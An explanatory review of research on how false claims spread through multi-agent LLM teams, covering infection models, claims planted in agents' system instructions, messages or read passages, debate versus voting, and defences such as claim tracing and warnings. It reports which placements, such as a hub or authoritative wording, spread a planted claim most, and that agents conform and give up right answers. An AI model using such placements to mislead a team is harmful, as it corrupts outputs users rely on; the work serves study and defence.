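In many teams, agents report to a central orchestrator or talk in a group chat, so a false claim can return to the agent that made it, now with another agent's support. This can't happen in a one-way chain. A team's topology is the pattern of which agents read each other's output. Xie and colleagues modelled a false claim as an infection that spreads along these links, then planted one in teams that ran on six popular frameworks (software kits for connecting agents).

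In five of the six teams, every agent eventually adopted the claim. But the result depended heavily on where the researchers put it. The same kind of claim sent as an ordinary message usually didn't reach the final output.

### The infection model

The model tracks a single false claim. Each agent *i* has an adoption probability *sᵢ*(*t*), the chance that it has adopted the claim by round *t*. Coverage, *S*(*t*), is the average of these probabilities across the team. If the probability is 1 for four of five agents and 0 for the fifth, coverage is 0.8. False consensus means that coverage stays above a chosen level for a set number of rounds.

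The spread depends on two rates. The transmission rate, *β*, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to one particular reader in one round. The recovery rate, *δ*, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round because it forgets, corrects itself or checks an outside source.

Suppose *β* is 0.3 and the analyst reads two agents that have both adopted the €420 million figure. The analyst escapes each of them with probability 0.7 and both with probability 0.49, so it adopts the figure 51% of the time. The general rule multiplies the chances of escape in the same way:

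*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *sⱼ*(*t*))]

The product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers the case where agent *i* already held the claim and keeps it, and the second covers the case where it didn't hold the claim and now picks it up.

This treats each agent's influence as independent, which is a strong assumption when both agents may have got the figure from the same source. The model also uses one *β* for every link, whether or not the receiving agent can check the claim.

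### When a small error grows

Early on, every adoption probability is small. The factor (1 − *sᵢ*) is then close to 1, and the bracket is close to *β* times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities, because products of small numbers hardly matter. That leaves

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(*t*) + *β* × (sum of *sⱼ*(*t*) over the agents that *i* reads).

How fast the sums can grow depends on the topology. Write down who reads whom as a table of ones and zeros, the matrix *A*. Its spectral radius, *ρ*, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Roughly, it is the factor by which the numbers grow if every agent keeps replacing its own number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Each round therefore multiplies a small infection by about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*. The infection grows if this is more than 1, which means

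*βρ* > *δ*.

This example uses five agents with *β* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.5. In a two-way star, a hub reads four workers and each worker reads the hub. If the hub starts with 2 and each worker with 1, adding up the neighbours' numbers gives the hub 4 and each worker 2. Every number doubles, so *ρ* is 2. In a full mesh, every agent reads the other four. If all five start with 1, each gets 4, so *ρ* is 4.

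| Topology | *ρ* | *βρ* | Early change per round | Where coverage settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.6 | × 1.1 | about 12% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 1.2 | × 1.7 | about 48% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | × 0.5 | 0% |

The last column comes from solving the full equation. An error can pass the threshold and still level off well short of a majority, so the threshold predicts whether an error will grow from a small start but not whether it will produce a false consensus.

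The first agent in the chain reads nobody, so its number becomes 0 after one step. The second agent's becomes 0 after two, and all five are 0 after five steps. The spectral radius measures feedback, and a one-way chain has none, so its spectral radius is always 0. It can therefore never meet the condition, however contagious the claim is. But if *β* is 0.9 and each agent reads its predecessor once, the claim still gets from the first agent to the fifth in a single pass 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time.

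This happened in the experiment Xie and colleagues used to calibrate the model. A one-way chain of five agents reached 92% coverage, although *βρ* was 0, which is below any possible *δ*. They don't discuss the conflict, but they describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The calibration has other weaknesses. The researchers planted a random codeword rather than a false claim, and they counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. So the experiment tested whether agents copy a string, not whether they believe something false. The curves matched the data closely, but the researchers adjusted two parameters to fit each curve to only four data points. The fitted *β* also ranged from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. In the model, *β* describes the agents and *A* describes the links, so rearranging the agents shouldn't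 change *β* this much. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of real planted claims, it typically missed the observed coverage by about 17 percentage points.

### Where the 100% figures come from

For the main experiment, Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents with roles such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer. The LangChain and MetaGPT teams ran as chains, the CrewAI and LangGraph teams as stars, and the AutoGen and CAMEL teams as group chats in which every agent reads every message. The false claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved.

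Every agent adopted the claim in every framework except LangChain, where final coverage averaged 89.2%. In the chains, the claim spread one agent at a time. In the stars, coverage jumped as soon as the hub adopted the claim, and in the group chats it saturated within three steps.

Reviewers did not reliably stop the spread. The reviewer in the LangChain team saw only what the earlier agents had written, and the one in the CrewAI team answered to a manager and never read the other workers' messages directly. Like the reviewer in Singh and Pawar's financial chain, a reviewer in this position can check whether the work is consistent, but that check won't catch a false notice that every agent has followed.

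The bigger problem is that the researchers put the claim in the entry agent's system instructions, which a developer gives an agent before any work begins. An agent is supposed to act on these instructions, for example when a developer tells it that a data source has moved. So the 100% figures mainly show how reliably a team of agents passes on what its developer has told it. This matters in practice because developers often leave outdated instructions in place, but it is weak evidence about what happens when an agent makes something up.

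A second set of experiments in the same paper tests this much better. The researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message between agents and checked whether it affected the final output. The tasks were data analysis, multi-step mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework and task. The false claim reached 0 to 12% of final outputs, except in MetaGPT on the mathematics tasks, where it reached 46.7%. Wording that made the claim sound authoritative raised the rates sharply in every framework.

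The two experiments are not perfectly comparable. They used different claims, and the first counts agents while the second counts finished outputs, so a claim could spread to half the agents without appearing in the output. But the gap between 100% and 12% is so large that the placement of the claim probably accounts for much of it.

### Hubs and workers

In the two star-shaped teams, Xie and colleagues also compared planting a claim in the hub with planting it in a worker. The claim reached 100% coverage in both teams when planted in the hub, but 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when planted in a worker. This makes sense because the hub has to accept a worker's claim before any other agent sees it.

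The worker figures are strangely low, though, since a single adopter in a team of four already makes 25% coverage. If these figures are averages of the final coverage, like the other results, then at least 61% of the LangGraph runs and 36% of the CrewAI runs ended with nobody holding the claim, not even the worker who had received it. Some of those workers may have dropped the claim, and in LangGraph the supervisor may never have called on them. Part of the gap between hub and worker could therefore come from claims that never began to spread.

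The theory correctly predicts the direction of this effect but underestimates its size. It ranks starting points by the weights used above to find the spectral radius, which were 2 for the hub and 1 for each worker. For a team of four, the predicted hub-to-worker ratio is about 1.7 to 1, but the observed ratios were 10.3 to 1 and 6.3 to 1. In a one-way chain, the same rule ranks the last agent as the most dangerous place for a false claim, although nobody reads that agent's output.

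### Do late corrections fail?

Xie and colleagues also argue that a false claim becomes harder to reverse the longer a team works with it, an effect they call consensus inertia. This is plausible because once an architect has designed a system around the wrong data source and an engineer has written code for it, correcting the claim also requires changing the design and the code.

Their evidence is a count of "polluted rounds", the amount of wrong material the team had produced before a correction arrived. It was 1.0 when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But a later correction will nearly always have more rounds before it, so the count partly measures elapsed time. To find out whether late corrections worked less well, the researchers would have had to give the same correction at different times and compare how often the team recovered. Pakhomov and colleagues'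 experiment on saved plans is stronger evidence that finished work can make an error persist.

### Tracing each claim to its source

As a defence, Xie and colleagues propose a program that intercepts every message between the agents without changing which agents message each other. It works in five steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, splits the message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately.
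2. The program compares each claim with a running record of earlier claims. The record shows where each claim came from, which other claims support or contradict it, and whether anything has confirmed it.
3. A small classifier labels the claim green if it follows from the confirmed claims, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if neither is true.
4. What happens to yellow claims depends on the setting. The fast mode forwards them with a warning tag, the balanced mode checks those that come from hubs, and the strict mode checks them all against a knowledge base, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.
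5. If any claim is red, the program sends the whole message back with the conflicting evidence and tells the agent to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, it removes claims that are still red and forwards the rest.

The researchers compared this defence with three others on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The figures are averages across plain and authoritative versions of the false claim.

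| Defence | Final output free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable clean output | Seconds per usable clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim record, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim record, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim record, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Blocking whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
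| Restricting handoffs | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The rise from 32% to at least 89% is relative to agents that review their own messages, not to unprotected teams. The defences in the last two rows both kept the claim out of roughly three quarters of final outputs, but mostly by making the outputs unusable. Strict checking gave the best protection and used more than four times as many tokens as self-review.

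Detecting false claims hardly helped unless the program could also send messages back. When the researchers kept the splitting and the labels but removed the program's power to block, only 3.1% of runs ended clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. These runs evidently used authoritative wording, since plain claims seldom got through anyway. Without the splitting, 40% of runs ended clean.

The fast mode never looks anything up, so it can block only claims that contradict something already on record, yet it did nearly as well as the strict mode. This is probably because the record often held a fact that contradicted the planted claim. The warning tags alone seem unlikely to explain the result, since labels achieved little without blocking. Real teams won't always have a contradicting fact on record. If the research agent invents a market total of €420 million and nothing on record mentions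 the market, the fast mode labels the claim yellow and lets it through with a tag. The strict mode would catch it only if the knowledge base contained the real total. The classifier also makes mistakes. In a test on claims from real logs, plus a few written examples, one in five of its green labels was wrong.

The growth condition was also a poor guide to final coverage when the defence was switched on. Strict checking cut the fitted *β* from 0.42 to 0.04 in LangGraph and from 0.26 to 0.05 in AutoGen. The fitted recovery rate *δ* was 0, so *βρ* was still above it and the condition predicted growth. But the predicted growth was only 7 to 15% a round, and the runs ended with coverage at 4% in LangGraph and 8% in AutoGen. The chain had reached 92% even though it was below the threshold. For a team that finishes in a few rounds, the speed of the spread matters more than whether the claim would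 eventually take over.

### More links, more agents, more rounds

A newer study supports the idea that connections between agents help false claims spread, but only when someone keeps feeding the team false claims. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents answer 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading one another's answers between rounds. Two agents ran on GPT-5.3, two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two on Qwen3.8-Max. The study's amplification factor is the team's hallucination rate in the last round divided by its rate in the first.

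Without planted claims, the factor was 0.94, so discussion removed slightly more errors than it added. With planted claims, it was 1.18 when the agents were connected in a ring, 1.37 when every agent read every other agent, and 1.45 in a scale-free network, where a few hubs have most of the links. The factor passed 1 when planted claims made up about 5% of the total and reached 1.96 at 30%. Increasing the number of agents from three to twelve raised it from 1.18 to 1.61.

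These results support Xie and colleagues' claim that hubs are dangerous, but not their growth condition. Under that condition, a full mesh should have been the worst topology because it has the highest spectral radius possible for six agents, but it was the second worst.

Jamshidi also reports that the undefended team hallucinated less than a single agent, at 11.8% compared with 13.1%, even though errors grew as the agents talked. This comparison may overstate the team's advantage, because the single agent's 13.1% looks like the result of GPT-5.3 working alone. GPT-5.3 had a hallucination rate of 12.4%, while the team's three models averaged 8.6%, which is lower than the team's own rate.

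The exact numbers deserve some caution because the tables are inconsistent. In one attack, the hallucination rate rose from 8.2% in the first round to 14.6% in the fifth, a factor of 1.78, but the reported factor is 1.28. Both factors show an increase, so the claim that planted errors grew is safer than any particular figure.

The study's defence gives less weight to unreliable agents, verifies their claims and cuts off the worst ones. Together, these measures reduced the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. When the researcher made the verifier's decisions wrong 30% of the time, the rate rose to 11.9%, about the same as without the defence.

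### When the design produces the contagion

In Jamshidi's experiment, a random draw decided whether an agent saw each neighbour's answer. A formula set the probability, which rose with the sender's confidence and the strength of the link between the two agents, and fell when they disagreed. So some of the effect of topology was built into the formula, before any language model read a neighbour's answer.

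Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, shows how badly an amplification factor can mislead. Liu measured how far each agent's answers were from an even spread over a set of categories, averaged this over the team, and divided the result by the same average for agents that didn't communicate. This is another kind of amplification factor, one that compares two groups rather than two points in time. In a simulation without language models, teams that exchanged text scored 0.84 and teams that exchanged images scored 1.40, so images appeared to make influence spread.

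But one module in the simulator treated images differently, by adding noise and a shift to each agent's answers. Liu switched it off and reran everything with the same random seeds. The score for images fell to 0.87 and the score for text didn't change. With the module on, agents scored around 1.5 even when they couldn't communicate and nothing had spread between them.

Liu derives from this a test for any claim that agents influence one another. The researcher switches off the part of the design that could produce the effect by itself, keeps everything else the same and measures again. The effect was an artefact if it disappears, and is a candidate for a real finding if it remains.

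Liu's own experiments with real models don't fully test whether communication causes amplification. Text-based teams with identical instructions scored about 1.0, but they communicated only through a program that mixed 30% of the team's average into each agent's answers every third step. This mixing can never push the average further from an even spread, so it could not have produced amplification, and the score is not evidence that talking is harmless. Teams of GPT-4o mini agents that looked at real images scored 1.72, which Liu takes as support for the simulation. But Liu did not test real agents that saw the images without communicating, which is the comparison that exposed the artefact in the simulation.

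For Jamshidi's networks, the test would be to deliver every message and see whether the hubs still make things worse. For Xie and colleagues, the obvious part to switch off is the system instruction. Their plain-message experiment comes close to doing that, and most of the spread disappeared. The gap between hubs and workers holds up better, because the claim was in the system instructions in both cases and only the agent's position differed.

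## Debates in which some agents have read a false passage

Xie and colleagues planted their most contagious claims in system instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. In a debate, agents are instead supposed to examine one another's answers before settling on one, so if a team can catch its members' mistakes by talking, it should do so here. The most careful experiment so far found that debate does no better than a simple vote when one agent in three is misled, but often recovers part of the loss when most of the agents are misled.

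### The hope that agents correct one another

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and reasoning and updated its own answer, a step that could be repeated for several rounds. With three ChatGPT agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, against 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. Sometimes the agents all started out wrong but reached the right answer, which a vote can't do. When the agents wrote biographies, they tended to disagree about facts the model was unsure of, and those facts dropped out of the text.

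Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Some of debate's early advantage over voting may have come from how answers were scored. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they extracted the final answers from the agents' text as Du and colleagues had, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, so that the scoring program stopped missing correct answers, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

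### Three agents and a false passage

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which no agent means to deceive, but some have read something false. This is probably the usual situation in practice, where an agent finds an inaccurate web page and believes it.

The MINT dataset has 1,142 questions of three kinds: multi-step factual questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences that test common sense, and judgments of whether most people would call an action ethical. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a false statement that points to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles such as rumour, satire and conspiracy theory, for a total of 10,278 passages. One question asks which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the false passage describes the country with the code 856 and how often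 travellers confuse the two.

The researchers first gave the passages to single agents running on three open-weight models (models that anyone can download): Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. A relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. An irrelevant passage or filler text usually lowered it by at most 6 points. The passage's style made little difference.

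Each debate had three copies of one model, and none, one, two or all three of them were given the plain false statement to read. An agent that had read it is called "exposed". The agents spoke in a fixed order for up to five turns. Under the voting rule, they voted anonymously after the third turn and continued if the vote was tied. Under the consensus rule, the last speaker's final position became the group's answer.

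The debates used only the 395 questions for which two language-model judges agreed that the false statement supported a wrong answer. These passages were also the most effective at misleading agents. On the ethics questions, they lowered a single agent's score by 57 to 81 points, compared with 14 to 27 for the rejected passages. The debate results therefore apply to quite misleading passages, and ordinary bad information would probably do less damage.

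### Why the comparison group changes the conclusion

On the ethics questions, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent that had read a false passage was right 17.5% of the time. A debate between one such agent and two that had not read the passage was right 73.1% of the time, so discussion appears to have protected the group.

Two of the three debaters never saw the passage, so they could have outvoted the third without any discussion. To separate the effect of discussion from that of voting, Becker and colleagues used an exposure-matched baseline. They drew three independent answers from the same model, showing it the passage for as many answers as there were exposed debaters, and took the majority answer. With one exposed agent, the majority answer was correct 84.8% of the time, nearly 12 percentage points better than the debate.

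| GPT-OSS-120B, ethics questions | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent exposed | 88.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| One of three | 73.1% | 65.2% | 84.8% |
| Two of three | 52.6% | 51.8% | 38.6% |
| All three | 43.0% | 43.0% | 30.1% |

The other models and tasks mostly follow the same pattern. With one exposed agent, debate was never significantly better than the baseline, and on the ethics questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models under voting. With two or three exposed agents, debate beat the baseline by up to 24 points under voting and up to 29 under consensus. The main exception was Llama, whose debates on the commonsense sentences did worse than the baseline however many agents had read the passage.

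Debate recovers only part of the loss. When all three agents had read the false passage, the debate still scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that hadn't read it.

The baseline matches what the agents read, but a debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the three independent answers used 900 to 4,800. More votes alone don't seem to explain the recovery, because voting over 15 independent exposed answers from GPT-OSS-120B was right 31.6% of the time on the ethics questions, hardly better than voting over three. But debaters also revise their answers several times, and they saw the passage in their role descriptions, whereas the baseline put it after the question. An exposed agent that reconsidered its answer alone might have recovered too. Becker and colleagues didn't test this, so the 24- and 29-point recoveries are weaker evidence that discussion helps than they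 appear to be.

### How the wrong answer gets around

In the study, agents that had read the false passage were at first less persuasive than unexposed agents, even though they had a passage to cite. When an unexposed agent disagreed with an exposed agent on the first turn, it switched to the exposed agent's answer by the second turn in 10 to 32% of cases, depending on the model and task. When it disagreed with another unexposed agent, it switched to that agent's answer in 26 to 71% of cases. By the third turn there was no clear difference.

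Over a whole debate, the exposed agent persuaded more peers than an unexposed agent did because it disagreed much more often, though it was no more persuasive in any one disagreement. On the first turn, it disagreed with 50 to 93% of its peers, compared with 7 to 39% for an unexposed agent. The comparison of persuasiveness is somewhat unfair to the exposed agent, since an unexposed agent that disagrees is usually right, and right answers should be easier to accept.

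The speaking order also mattered. Agents that disagreed with the exposed agent adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0 to 17% when it spoke first. Part of this gap probably comes from the way the researchers counted. When the exposed agent speaks first, the others see its answer before giving their own, so any that disagree have already resisted it once, whereas when it speaks last they disagree before hearing it.

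Under the consensus rule, though, the order matters simply because the last speaker decides. When one agent had read the false passage, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on the ethics questions and, for GPT-OSS-120B, on the commonsense sentences. Most of the difference came from debates where that agent spoke last. When all three agents had read the passage, consensus did about as well as voting or better.

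Unexposed agents seldom persuaded an exposed agent to correct its mistake. In debates among five agents, only 10 to 36% of the exposed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one, even though some of these debates included four unexposed agents.

### One sentence of warning

The simplest defence in the study is to add a warning to every agent's instructions that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect", with an instruction to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning significantly improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points under voting and 28 under consensus. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-120B on the commonsense sentences, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 72.7%. The warning helped less when only one agent had read the passage,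 because the other two usually won the vote anyway.

A warning could also make agents distrust good information, so Becker and colleagues repeated the debates with true passages and with none. Under voting, they found no significant loss. Under consensus, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 5 points on the commonsense sentences when all three agents had read a true passage, and 7 points when none had read a passage. The tests used about 100 to 150 questions per task, too few to rule out a loss of several points elsewhere. The warning still looks worthwhile for a team that reads unvetted web pages, but less clearly so for a team that works from a trusted database.

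They also tried a verifier, an extra agent that read the debate and listed every claim the task didn't support. It changed 2 to 25% of the final answers without reliably improving accuracy, and made two models 7 to 8 points worse on the ethics questions. The researchers think this happened because the verifier reported only after the agents had stated their solutions. Its instructions may also have contributed, since a list of everything the task doesn't support includes true background knowledge, which agents need to answer factual questions.

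### The argument that debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues offer a theory of why debate so often fails to beat voting. They model each agent as a set of weights, one for each possible answer.

1. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on all the others. It answers at random in proportion to the weights, so it is right 60% of the time.
2. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it sees it. Its total weight rises from 10 to 15.
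3. If the agents it reads are on average as reliable as it is, three of the five answers should be right.
4. The expected weight on the right answer is now 6 + 3 = 9 out of 15, which is 60% again.

In general, an agent with a total weight of *A* and a probability *p* of being right has a weight of *pA* on the right answer. After it reads *n* answers, its expected probability of being right is

(*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

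Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale, meaning the best forecast of the next value is the current one. In a single debate, the agent's probability can still rise to 11/15, or 73%, if all five answers happen to be right, or fall to 40% if all five are wrong. But over many debates the gains and losses cancel out, and any advantage over a single agent comes from the vote.

Their experiments support using a vote rather than a debate. Across seven benchmarks, five Qwen2.5-7B agents averaged 76.9% accuracy by voting, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single agent. The results fit less well with the claim that debate itself neither raises nor lowers accuracy on average. On one set of logic questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 49% after the first round to 40% after the fifth.

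### When the agents hold different evidence

The third step fails when some agents have read a false passage, because the agents an unexposed debater reads are then less reliable than it is. In the baseline's format, GPT-OSS-120B answered about 86% of the ethics questions correctly without the passage and about 32% with it. A group with one exposed agent therefore averages 68%.

With these figures and a starting weight of 10 for every agent in the model, each unexposed agent's accuracy is expected to fall from 86% to 82% after one round, while the exposed agent's rises from 32% to 40%. The group average stays at 68%, which agrees with a more general result that Choi and colleagues prove for groups in which everyone reads everyone and all start with equal total weights. But the chance that the majority is right drops from about 82% to 79%, because the two unexposed agents, who decided most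 questions before the round, are now less accurate. With two exposed agents, the same calculation shows that chance rising slightly, from 48% to 49%.

Even this simple model correctly predicts the direction of change in both cases, though Becker and colleagues measured much bigger changes. Discussion pulls everyone towards the average, which hurts a group with a good majority and slightly helps a group with a bad one.

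The case where all three agents are exposed is harder to explain. They are equally misled, so the third step holds again and debate should not change their average accuracy. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gained 13 points over the baseline on the ethics questions, and GLM-4.7-Flash gained 24. Unless the different prompts or the chance to revise account for these gains, the second step must be wrong as well. Real agents read the reasons for each answer as well as counting the answers, and an agent may well detect that another agent's argument conflicts with information it already has.

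*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theory alongside a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two theories are compatible because they start from different assumptions about how agents use what they read.

### Giving up a correct answer

Agents can also go wrong in a debate when none of them has read a false passage. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared votes before and after debate in groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Many of the changes were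 within the margin of error, and for groups of three GPT-4o mini agents they were all less than a point. Even so, the study found that agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' responses.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) argues that an agent doesn't always change its answer because of pressure. A model may answer differently when asked the same question twice, and joining a majority is often sensible. The useful comparison is between an agent in a debate and one that reconsiders its answer alone.

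*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with solitary revision, in which each agent saw and revised only its own previous answer. It tested teams of ten identical agents on hard mathematics and science questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and its accuracy was the same or lower. In the worst settings, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, and reading their peers' reasoning led them to abandon 70.0% of the answers that had been correct. Conformity was high even when agents read just two peers. The models were small, the agents had no assigned roles, and the researchers tested two of the models on only 100 questions from each benchmark, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

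Agents that give in to a group may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that answered alone and then faced a unanimous group that disagreed. When agents could not see their earlier answers, those that gave in still represented their original premise internally, in all four models tested. Hiding the answer also changed how often agents gave in, from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Keeping an agent's first answer in its context seems to make it much harder to sway, at least for some models.

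A single dissenter with the right answer may also help. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work by Kumarappan and Mujoo in which one such dissenter sharply reduced how often agents yielded. This fits the finding that exposed agents do most of their damage by disagreeing often, since when no other agent dissents, their answer is the only alternative.

### Debates that improve the answer

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. The group of three different models in Wynn and colleagues' experiment gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on school mathematics but lost 1.2 on commonsense questions. The challenge is to keep the corrections that debate produces while preventing agents from switching from right answers to wrong ones.

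To estimate how much this would help, Choi and colleagues let agents change wrong answers but locked in every right one. The Qwen agents' average rose from 71% to 83% after five rounds. No real system can do this, because it would have to know the right answers. A practical substitute, in which agents keep an answer that matches the majority, reached about 75%, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than voting before the debate.

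*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a more promising approach, which makes two changes to ordinary debate. The debate starts from answers chosen for variety, so that the right one is more likely to be among them. Agents also state how confident they are and take the others' confidence into account. For this to work, the confidence has to be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Debates with these changes consistently beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. In the theory's terms, agents no longer give every answer the same weight, so support for right answers can grow on average.

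It is less clear whether this would help against a false passage. An agent that has read a convincing falsehood might state its wrong answer with high confidence, and the others would then give that answer more weight.

True information sometimes spreads better than false information. Becker and colleagues also ran debates in which one agent or all three had read a true passage that supported the right answer. On the commonsense sentences, one informed agent gave the group 48 to 81% of the benefit that three gave, while one misinformed agent did only 25 to 28% of the damage that three did. The gap was smaller on the factual questions, and GLM-4.7-Flash didn't show it there. Perhaps a commonsense answer is easy to recognise as right once another agent has pointed it out, whereas an agent that doesn't know Cambodia's calling code has little to check a claim against.

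## Groups of Claude agents: unreliable reports, scattered facts and shared code

An agent that depends on its teammates for information can be misled by one bad report if it trusts them too readily, but if it trusts them too little, the team may lose a fact that only one member knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers experiments on both problems, and others in which many similar agents shared a job queue or a codebase. All the agents ran on the company's Claude models. The best of these models, Mythos 5, handled both problems fairly well, while groups of the other models usually failed to use what only one member knew.

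### One scout that lies

In the lying experiment, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on reports from four scouts, which are scripts rather than models. Each scout sees a different part of the world, with some overlap. One of them lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decisions. Nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it can notice because the overlap means a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

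Anthropic compared the models with two reference policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. Suppose traffic moves at 30 km/h on the north road and 36 km/h on the south road. Two honest scouts report 30 for the north road and the liar reports 90. The average is 50, so a listener that trusts everyone takes the north road. A listener that has excluded the liar compares 30 with 36 and takes the faster south road. Two scouts are needed to expose the liar because when only two reports conflict, either could be false.

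As the dishonest scout lied more often, routing accuracy fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Choosing between the two routes at random would score 0.5, so the Sonnet models gained little from the reports, even though most came from honest scouts. Newer models did better than older ones in all four scenarios Anthropic tested.

The script makes this liar easier to catch than most sources of error in a real team, because only one scout is ever wrong and it keeps lying. Hallucinations can come from any agent, so excluding one source wouldn't get rid of them. The policy also fails if two scouts repeat the same false report, because they would contradict an honest scout and the listener would exclude the honest one. The script makes the task harder in one respect, because the listener can't ask a scout how it knows, as it could in a real team.

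### Facts that only one agent has

The other trust experiment uses a "hidden profile", a social psychology task in which the facts everyone shares point to the wrong option and the facts that would reveal the right one are scattered among the group's members.

Suppose four agents are helping the air-purifier company choose between two filter suppliers, and every advantage counts equally. All four know three advantages of supplier A and one of supplier B. Each also knows one further advantage of B that the others don't. Each agent therefore sees three points for A and two for B, so without discussion all four vote for A. But together they know five advantages of B, so B is the better choice. If only one agent shares its private fact, the other three see a tie. All four prefer B only once at least three have shared theirs.

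Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on choices like this in hiring, investment and property, with 400 episodes per model. Most of the group voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17 to 36% with the other models. Groups using the other models would have done better by tossing a single coin, which would be right half the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

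Other models share this weakness. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

To find out where the groups go wrong, they also made every agent state everything it knew in its first message on 18 of the tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. So the agents could believe and combine one another's facts once they saw them, and the groups had failed mainly because no agent mentioned those facts. Weaker models tended to agree on the leading option before they had shared their private facts. Simply telling the agents to share everything was less effective, and GPT-4.1 reached only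 46.7% on three tasks that way.

A better discussion procedure helps a lot. When Li and colleagues had each agent give one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, for two rounds before the vote, GPT-4.1 reached 80%. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used a program that monitors the discussion and chooses who speaks next and what about. It might prompt the quietest agent for a new fact, or ask the agent that disagrees most to explain why. Across 12 models, this raised average accuracy from 26% with a fixed speaking order to 83%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro went from 43% to 100%, above the 95% it scored when every agent had all the facts and there was no discussion. The other Claude models might therefore improve a lot with a better procedure, although Anthropic doesn't report trying one.

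### Why more suspicion can hurt

Anthropic argues that making an agent more suspicious in general would fix one of these tasks and make the other worse. The two examples above show why. Suppose an agent gives full weight to what it knows itself or hears from two sources, and a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, to a claim from only one teammate.

On the roads, the listener's estimate for the north road is then

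(30 + 30 + 90*w*) / (2 + *w*),

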